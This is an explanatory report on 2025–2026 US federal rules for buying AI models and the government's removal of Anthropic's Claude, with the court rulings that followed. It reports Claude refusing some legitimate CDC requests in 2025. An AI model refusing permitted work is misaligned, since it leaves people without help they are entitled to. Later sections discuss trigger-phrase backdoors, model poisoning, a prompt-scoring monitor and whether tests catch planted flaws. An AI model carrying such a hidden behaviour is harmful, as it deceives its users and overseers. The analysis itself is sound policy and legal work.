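President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. He wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, but that it had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy "to ideological agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). One of his examples was a model that would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but would make them for people of other races.

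The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write two principles into every new contract for a language model.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A supplier whose model gives slanted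 answers might therefore still comply if it publishes the instructions behind them.

M-26-04 requires agencies to ask every supplier for four things:

- its usage policy
- the documents, known as model, system or data cards, that summarise how it trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that thinks the use calls for more information can also request the system prompt, the kinds of output the safety filter blocks, bias test results, and details of any training done outside the United States. If the seller did not develop the model, the agency can ask what the seller added, such as its own filter or further training. Vought told agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

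These disclosures would help an agency find out who controls what in the chain from supplier to user. But Vought acknowledged that when an agency buys through a reseller or integrator, the available information will depend on the developer's willingness to help.

Each agency judges compliance for itself. Vought set no pass mark, named no standard test and created no central office to settle disagreements. Agencies must give their staff a way to report violations. They should also label the requirements as material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a problem. Termination for default is a severe sanction because it would also damage the supplier's record for later bids.

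The rules reached existing contracts more slowly. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and should amend older contracts before extending them, if not sooner. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. M-26-04 does not cover models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, although agencies should check those too. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

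### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads contracting policy at the Pentagon, sent its buyers templates for applying the two principles. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on DefenseScoop's reporting, described three attachments. The office that wants a model uses the first to choose which disclosures to demand. The second has wording for the solicitation and the third for the contract.

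A contractor that receives written notice of an apparently noncompliant output has 15 business days to respond, MeriTalk reported. If the contractor fails to take the required corrective action, the department has contractual grounds to act against it. Buyers may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase, so two offices could hold the same supplier to different terms. Lyskawa (2026) wrote in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials might apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller contractors. If smaller contractors were deterred, the department would depend even more on the few large suppliers.

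The deadline may also affect how suppliers correct a model. Three weeks is too short to train a new frontier model, so a company would probably edit the system prompt or tighten a filter instead. It can limit these fixes to one customer, but they are crude, since an instruction meant to stop one kind of answer can also change answers that nobody complained about.

M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. Vought only encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The category excludes routine office work, so the memorandum probably covers a Pentagon chatbot that drafts job descriptions but not a model in a targeting system. According to The Vanguard USA, DefenseScoop's report did not make clear how the October templates treat national security systems.

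Suppliers to the exempt systems face similar demands under other orders. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" in January. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which bars the military and intelligence agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026). It also requires contract clauses to stop companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system, and directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. A supplier could therefore lose its contracts over its general conduct, even if nobody complained about a particular answer.

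### GSA's contract clause

GSA wrote its own AI contract clause in 2026 and changed it a great deal between drafts. The first draft, dated 6 March, would have barred contractors from refusing to produce an output because of a discretionary company policy, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). GSA also wanted a licence to use the models "for any lawful Government purpose". These terms would have given civilian agencies much the same freedom from suppliers' usage policies that Hegseth had demanded for the military.

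Companies objected, and GSA dropped the sweeping licence in a second draft on 17 June. That draft still required contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles". On 3 August the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations welcomed the changes but urged GSA to remove the principles too, because they were ill-defined.

GSA issued the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity. They can probably meet this duty by showing the efforts they made, even if the model sometimes gives a bad answer.

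The government gave up less power than the softer wording suggests. It may still test models automatically for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. After a termination for cause, the contractor may also have to pay the cost of removing its model, up to 25 percent of the order's value. The clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms where they conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But the "any lawful purpose" licence is gone, so a supplier's usage policy should still apply where the clause doesn't contradict it.

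The clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse. However, a company that resells someone else's model may not know that such a change has happened. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors can be responsible for meeting the requirements even when they do not control the model. It also lists exit planning and moving data to another system among the subjects of the clause, and rules on these could reduce lock-in.

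GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that it can use immediately. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, will follow. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA plans to add the clause to existing contracts on its main purchasing schedule through mass modifications. Agencies order ChatGPT and Claude through that schedule, so the clause should also apply to the OneGov suppliers.

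Suppliers now face two versions of the rules. GSA's clause, which contains the softer duty, took effect one day before Tenaglia sent out templates based on the original principles. Civilian agencies must still follow M-26-04, so those that buy through GSA may have to add their own terms.

### Quality control or political pressure

Governments have good reason to care how their models answer. Agencies use them to help deliver benefits, and the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses one to help review clinical trial plans and identify inspection priorities, according to Lawfare. These models should not invent facts or quietly favour a party. Civil servants must be nonpartisan in their work, and it seems reasonable to hold their software to the same standard.

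In *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, Matthew Ferraro (2025), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, describes the rules as limited. He notes that M-26-04 does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model and mainly requires suppliers to disclose how they built their models. Suppliers can still sell whatever they like to everyone else. If an agency complains unreasonably, the supplier can correct the answer, argue that it already complies, or give up the contract.

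Critics doubt that anyone can apply the neutrality rule impartially. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". If that is right, someone has to decide which slant is acceptable, and under this rule officials of the current administration do. Trump's order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideologies to keep out. FedScoop also reports that some experts think the order lets the administration control what information people can get from AI tools.

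Officials could use M-26-04 mostly to catch invented facts and still use it to punish a supplier for an answer that embarrasses the president. The memo has few protections against the second use, because the agency that complains also judges the complaint. A supplier could challenge a contract termination in court, but changing the answer would probably be cheaper.

The effect on the public depends on whether suppliers make such changes only for the government. Vought's list of possible disclosures includes system instructions that an agency can add to a base model. A supplier could use these to address a complaint without affecting other users. It might still prefer to train one model that satisfies everybody, because separate versions cost more to build and test. The public would then get the government's preferred answers as well. Ferraro notes that the US government is the world's largest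 buyer of goods and services and that its demands can influence how companies develop products. The revenue from a $1 licence gave suppliers little reason to comply, but access to millions of potential paying users gives them a stronger one.

GSA replaced the neutrality duties in its draft with "reasonable efforts" after critical comments from industry. This suggests that companies can get a general rule changed while it is still a draft. A single company that receives a notice about one answer is in a weaker position, particularly if its competitors have already given way.

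It would be difficult to prove that these rules had changed a model. A shift in political answers after December 2025 would not be enough, because companies retrain models for many reasons. Better evidence would be a lasting difference between the government and public versions of the same model, or a supplier's record of a correction that followed a notice. Outsiders are unlikely to see such records, because suppliers answer notices privately. The disclosure rules also do not specifically address changes made to please the US government. Under M-26-04, an agency can ask what a supplier changed to comply with another government's regulations, and GSA's clause requires contractors to disclose changes they made at a foreign government's request.

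## The 2026 order to remove Claude from the US government

In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use it. Several civilian agencies cut off access the same day. The Pentagon, which relied on Claude for classified work, took about seven months to do so. The episode is the best evidence so far of how fast the government can replace a model it depends on.

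### Two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's limits on military use were already in force then, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before March 2026.

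In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude in mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons in emails to Emil Michael between December and March. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He described both limits as facts about a product Anthropic had trained and tested, and said he was not second-guessing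 how the military ran its operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted other terms.

Pentagon officials objected to any private company having a say in military decisions, and they cited specific incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyers argued that undisclosed guardrails of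 this kind, reflecting the company's private morality, could endanger troops and civilians.

These incidents give the Pentagon a reasonable case for buying from someone else. A refusal that annoys a CDC employee could get people killed in combat, and a commander cannot wait for a company to respond. Anthropic did not dispute that the department could choose another supplier, and the lawsuits concern the government's other actions against the company.

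### From the ultimatum to the two designations

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

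These two threats are hard to reconcile as judgments about Claude, since the first implies that it is too risky to buy and the second that the government needs it too much to lose access. They make more sense as bargaining, because carrying out either one would have hurt the company.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed. He told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to stop. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

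A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from hosting Claude for a hospital. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

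Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its appeal brief that it did not receive the full determination under one of the laws until 19 March. On 2 March, Michael had signed the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but he kept negotiating. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract on 4 March, writing, "I think we are very close here."

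### Shut-offs within days

The agencies' own records, which the government had to file in court, show how quickly they acted.

| When | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 27 February | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced that it was ending all use |
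| 27 February | State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude and prohibited its use |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use, and had removed the models by the end of the week |
| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Late February to early March | Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its Claude accounts |
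| Late February to early March | NASA | Ended at least some access |
| Late February to early March | Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude from a website |
| Late February to early March | National Nuclear Security Administration | Paused projects that used Claude and issued stop-work orders |
| Late February to early March | Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks |
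| Late February to early March | Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from the systems of several offices |

Most of these agencies could shut off Claude without replacing it first, because they mainly had to close chatbot accounts. Staff who needed a replacement could use the near-free licences for ChatGPT and Gemini. The records contain little about how much work the shut-offs interrupted. On 2 March, after the president had ordered Claude's removal, officials at Health and Human Services were still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so the department had not yet worked out what relied on Claude.

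The speed also shows how much control one person had. Civilian agencies normally choose their own software, but a single social media post made a dozen of them drop a product, and Judge Lin found that agency after agency cited the president's order as the reason. The State Department's instruction gave "Per POTUS" as its justification. A president could presumably order agencies to adopt a particular model just as easily, although signing contracts and installing the software would take longer.

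Lin suspended the orders with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Civilian agencies could then use Claude again, and the Pentagon could still switch suppliers by lawful means.

### The Pentagon's seven months

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Lin's ruling dates his memorandum 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, dates it 6 March. On either date, the 180 days ended at the start of September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, so the department seems to have allowed itself about another month.

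Three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson saying in early October that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. If they are right, the department finished removing Claude very close to the September deadline or slightly after it.

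Claude therefore remained in use when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The BBC's sources said it supported US operations there. Analysts used Palantir's Maven platform to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. The removal affected Maven, which some US allies also use to share intelligence.

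Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven. To replace a model in such a system, engineers have to connect the new one, rewrite the prompts, check how it handles the same images and reports, and get it approved for a classified network. The department signed agreements with eight companies for classified work in May, and two people told the BBC that OpenAI's tools had since spread in parts of the military. It is unclear which model took over most of Claude's work in Maven.

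The Pentagon does not appear to have published the cost of the removal, but contractors bore some of it. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

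Seven months is a rough estimate of how long a planned replacement takes, and an emergency replacement could go better or worse. In 2026 the Pentagon had the advantages that it chose its own deadline, Anthropic offered to help with the transition, and the installed copies of Claude kept working because the company could not switch them off. If officials had found a dangerous fault in Claude on 28 February, they would have had to choose between a faulty model and none in the first days of a war. But the department might also have moved faster in an emergency, since it had permission to take six months and no strong reason to hurry while Claude was useful. Its new agreements should also make the next replacement faster, if it keeps the alternatives running and tests them on the same work.

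### Continued interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before announcing on 7 April that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials discussed the possibility of working together. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

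Lin thought this interest was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic might sabotage its models. The appeals court in Washington gave the point less weight, describing the government's continued work with the company as limited. Officials could have distrusted Anthropic and still wanted a cybersecurity tool they could not get elsewhere, especially if they could keep it away from weapons and targeting. But then the Pentagon would have had a way to manage the risk short of total exclusion, and both laws required Hegseth to consider such alternatives.

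### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. The case in California concerned the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252, a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from national security systems. The case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, whereas the 2018 act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

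On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech. Lin relied on the officials' own words to find a retaliatory motive. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk increased when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

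She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The company lost its eligibility for federal work and part of its reputation before anyone told it what the evidence was or let it respond. According to Lin, Anthropic could easily have corrected a basic misunderstanding about how its technology worked if given the chance.

Finally, Lin found that the designation violated section 3252. She read the law as covering secret sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He completed it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

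Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also cleared five agencies, including NASA and Health and Human Services, of one claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion,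 which Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority held that the 2018 act does not require malice. It read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic could pose a risk just by training the model in ways that might limit what the Pentagon can do. This part of the decision is compatible with Lin's, since the judges were interpreting different words.

The two courts disagree more directly about process and speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority noted Anthropic eventually responded and its answers did not change Hegseth's findings. The majority also thought the approaching war justified acting quickly. Lin had rejected a similar argument, writing that Hegseth's commitment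 to his decision did not prove he would have ignored better information. Her view seems more convincing, because an official who has publicly announced a decision will rarely reverse it, which is why the law calls for a response beforehand. The Pentagon also went on using Anthropic's product until the autumn, so it is difficult to see why it could not have waited a week or two for the company's reply.

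The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and found no causal connection to Anthropic's public statements. The ultimatum of 24 February supports this reading, because Hegseth tied his threat to a contract term and not to anything Amodei had said in public. Amodei had also written about AI safety for years without being punished. But the majority's account does not easily explain Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. Anthropic's refusal probably started the process, and its public criticism probably made the punishment harsher.

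### Where the cases stand

Civilian agencies can buy Claude because Lin's permanent injunction blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the section 3252 designation. The Pentagon can still exclude it under the 2018 act. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, and only from work on that contract. For example, a company that builds radar for the Pentagon could normally keep using Claude in its accounts department.

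On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the panel gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and ignored both the act's notice requirements and direct evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

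The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Petitions for a full-court rehearing usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed Lin's August decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentioned no such appeal in its 13 November account of the litigation.

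### What each side could make the other do

Anthropic had less leverage than its position on classified networks might suggest. It could refuse a contract term, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using the copies it already had, and other companies were willing to sign. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The quality of Anthropic's product gave it some leverage, though not enough to keep its place at the Pentagon. That quality probably explains why Michael kept negotiating after the designation and why agencies wanted Mythos.

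The government could do far more damage than Anthropic could, but it did not get what it asked for either. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The courts prevented much of this harm, but only after four weeks, by which time customers and agencies had begun to leave.

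Other suppliers may have learned the most from the dispute. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and 38 employees of AI companies told her that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. The D.C. Circuit gave suppliers a commercial reason for caution as well, by reading the 2018 act to let the Pentagon treat ordinary safety training as a supply chain risk even if the supplier disclosed it and meant no harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same logic would apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The safest course for a company that trains models would be to find out which refusals the Pentagon dislikes and remove them before offering the model for sale.

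## What Anthropic could change in a delivered model: the findings of two courts

Both lawsuits over the removal of Claude raised the question of what Anthropic could still do to a model after the Pentagon installed it. Pentagon officials first claimed that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later stopped arguing this in the California case, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no such access. The D.C. Circuit still upheld one of the two designations, because a company also influences a model by training it before delivery.

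### How Claude Gov reaches the Pentagon

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and officials use it through platforms that Anthropic's partners run, according to Lin's August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

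Anthropic uses training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy to prevent misuse of the commercial Claude. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. The commercial safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a request or change an answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and Lin did not identify who can.

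The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up. Anthropic cannot enforce this policy with software and does not directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If officials broke the rules, the company would have to hear about it from someone else and then rely on a contract with the platform partners that had agreed to the policy. Only a refusal trained into the model could have stopped a user from breaking the rules in the moment.

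The weights of an installed copy of Claude Gov do not change with use. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or read users' prompts. Even a small change requires Anthropic to train a new model, which someone else then has to install in place of the old one.

The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that resemble its intended uses and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

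Most of this description comes from written declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon controls the systems and had audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and the Pentagon's lawyers neither contradicted the executives nor claimed that the audit had found anything. This makes the description much more credible than if it rested on the executives' word alone. It is also consistent with Amazon's account of how it hosts suppliers' models on Bedrock.

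Lin's findings apply only to Claude on the Pentagon's national security systems, not to Anthropic's own online service. Although Anthropic cannot stop Claude Gov, a cloud company or an integrator could still interrupt the model by switching off its own platform.

### The memorandum of 2 March

Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. Lin wrote that it contained the government's entire rationale. Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt the military had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of "hidden biases or backdoors".

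The word "backdoor" can mean a secret way into a running system, such as a connection through which a company sends commands. It can also mean a behaviour trained into a model to appear only in chosen circumstances, such as after a particular phrase. Only the first kind requires the company to have access after delivery, so the second would work even on an air-gapped network. Lin understood Michael's assessment to rest mainly on the first kind, and she noted that nothing in the government's records explained how Anthropic could get in.

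The claim about drift had a similar problem. Anthropic cannot introduce new data into a copy it cannot access, and a static model does not degrade on its own. A model can become less useful as its training data goes out of date, and its answers can change if an integrator connects it to different documents, but the supplier does not cause either change after delivery.

In a separate argument about the contract, Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by restricting the military beyond what the law requires, and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He also claimed that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he based this claim on the alleged demand that officials call Anthropic for an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage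 policy. A duty to call Anthropic could have delayed an operation if officials honoured it, but the installed model would have kept running whether or not they called.

### What the government dropped and what it kept

The government's account changed within a month. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to installed models was "not DoW's true concern". They focused instead on "model poisoning", the possibility that Anthropic would deliberately corrupt a new version before delivering it.

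| Allegation in the memorandum | The government's later position | Lin's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Dropped | Anthropic has no access to installed models |
| Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data | No longer argued separately | Installed models do not change on their own |
| A new version could contain hidden flaws | Kept, as the risk of model poisoning | Many suppliers could attempt this; the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it |
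| Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" | Kept, as one reason for distrust | Openly stated contract terms are not sabotage |

Lin treated the change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. She reasoned that if officials had really believed a company could shut down their systems in wartime, they would presumably have kept that claim at the centre of their case. Alternatively, Michael may have misunderstood how Claude Gov worked and corrected himself during the litigation. Lin wrote that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding". But an honest mistake of this size would have been a good reason to redo the assessment, and the Pentagon continued to defend the designation.

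The surviving allegation describes something technically possible. Anthropic trains the next version of Claude, and a supplier that wanted to plant a flaw would do it during training. Lin answered that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had no reason to act on fears about future versions before hearing from the company.

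At a hearing on 30 July, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026). This is partly reasonable, because a buyer who cannot inspect a product has to judge the seller instead, and the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic. However, if the Pentagon's tests cannot show that Claude is safe, they also cannot show that the OpenAI, Google and xAI models it was testing as replacements are safe.

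The tests are probably more useful than the government's lawyers suggested. They should catch a model that often refuses to help with targeting, because testers would try such requests, but they could easily miss a behaviour that appears only after one unusual phrase. Lin accepted that the tests were adequate because the government offered no evidence to the contrary, though nobody showed her how often they find planted flaws.

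### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The government's clearest example of Claude obstructing official work came from a civilian agency. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Lin's ruling does not describe the prompts. Disease researchers have ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but a company that sells to the public also has reasons to make its model cautious about them. A rule that was sensible for most customers could easily have hindered specialists.

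The limits that Anthropic had set in advance for all its commercial customers also applied to the CDC's staff, so the refusals required no action against the agency. It is unclear whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the real-time safeguards, because the commercial version has both. The source matters because the operator of a safety filter can adjust it in minutes, but a refusal that comes from training usually lasts until the supplier delivers a different model, unless someone finds an instruction that avoids it. Either way, the CDC could not fix the problem alone, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency.

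The CDC's staff could at least see that something was wrong, because a refusal is obvious to the user. Users might never notice if a model left an inconvenient study out of a summary.

The two courts gave the episode different weight. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals ruling, reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC. The Pentagon had warned that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the majority considered this a reasonable concern. Lin gave the episode little weight because the CDC was using a different version of Claude. She also found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had imposed the limits maliciously or carelessly.

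The refusals show that a supplier's earlier choices can disrupt legitimate government work. They are much weaker evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses military users, because Anthropic tailored that model for them. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, outside the negotiations over its usage limits. A count of refusals on real military tasks would be much better evidence than the CDC episode or Anthropic's recollection. Only the Pentagon and its contractors could have produced that count, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

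### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The two laws that Hegseth used define a supply chain risk in similar language, but the differences were enough to produce opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
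| Whether the supplier must intend harm | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority; yes, according to the dissent |
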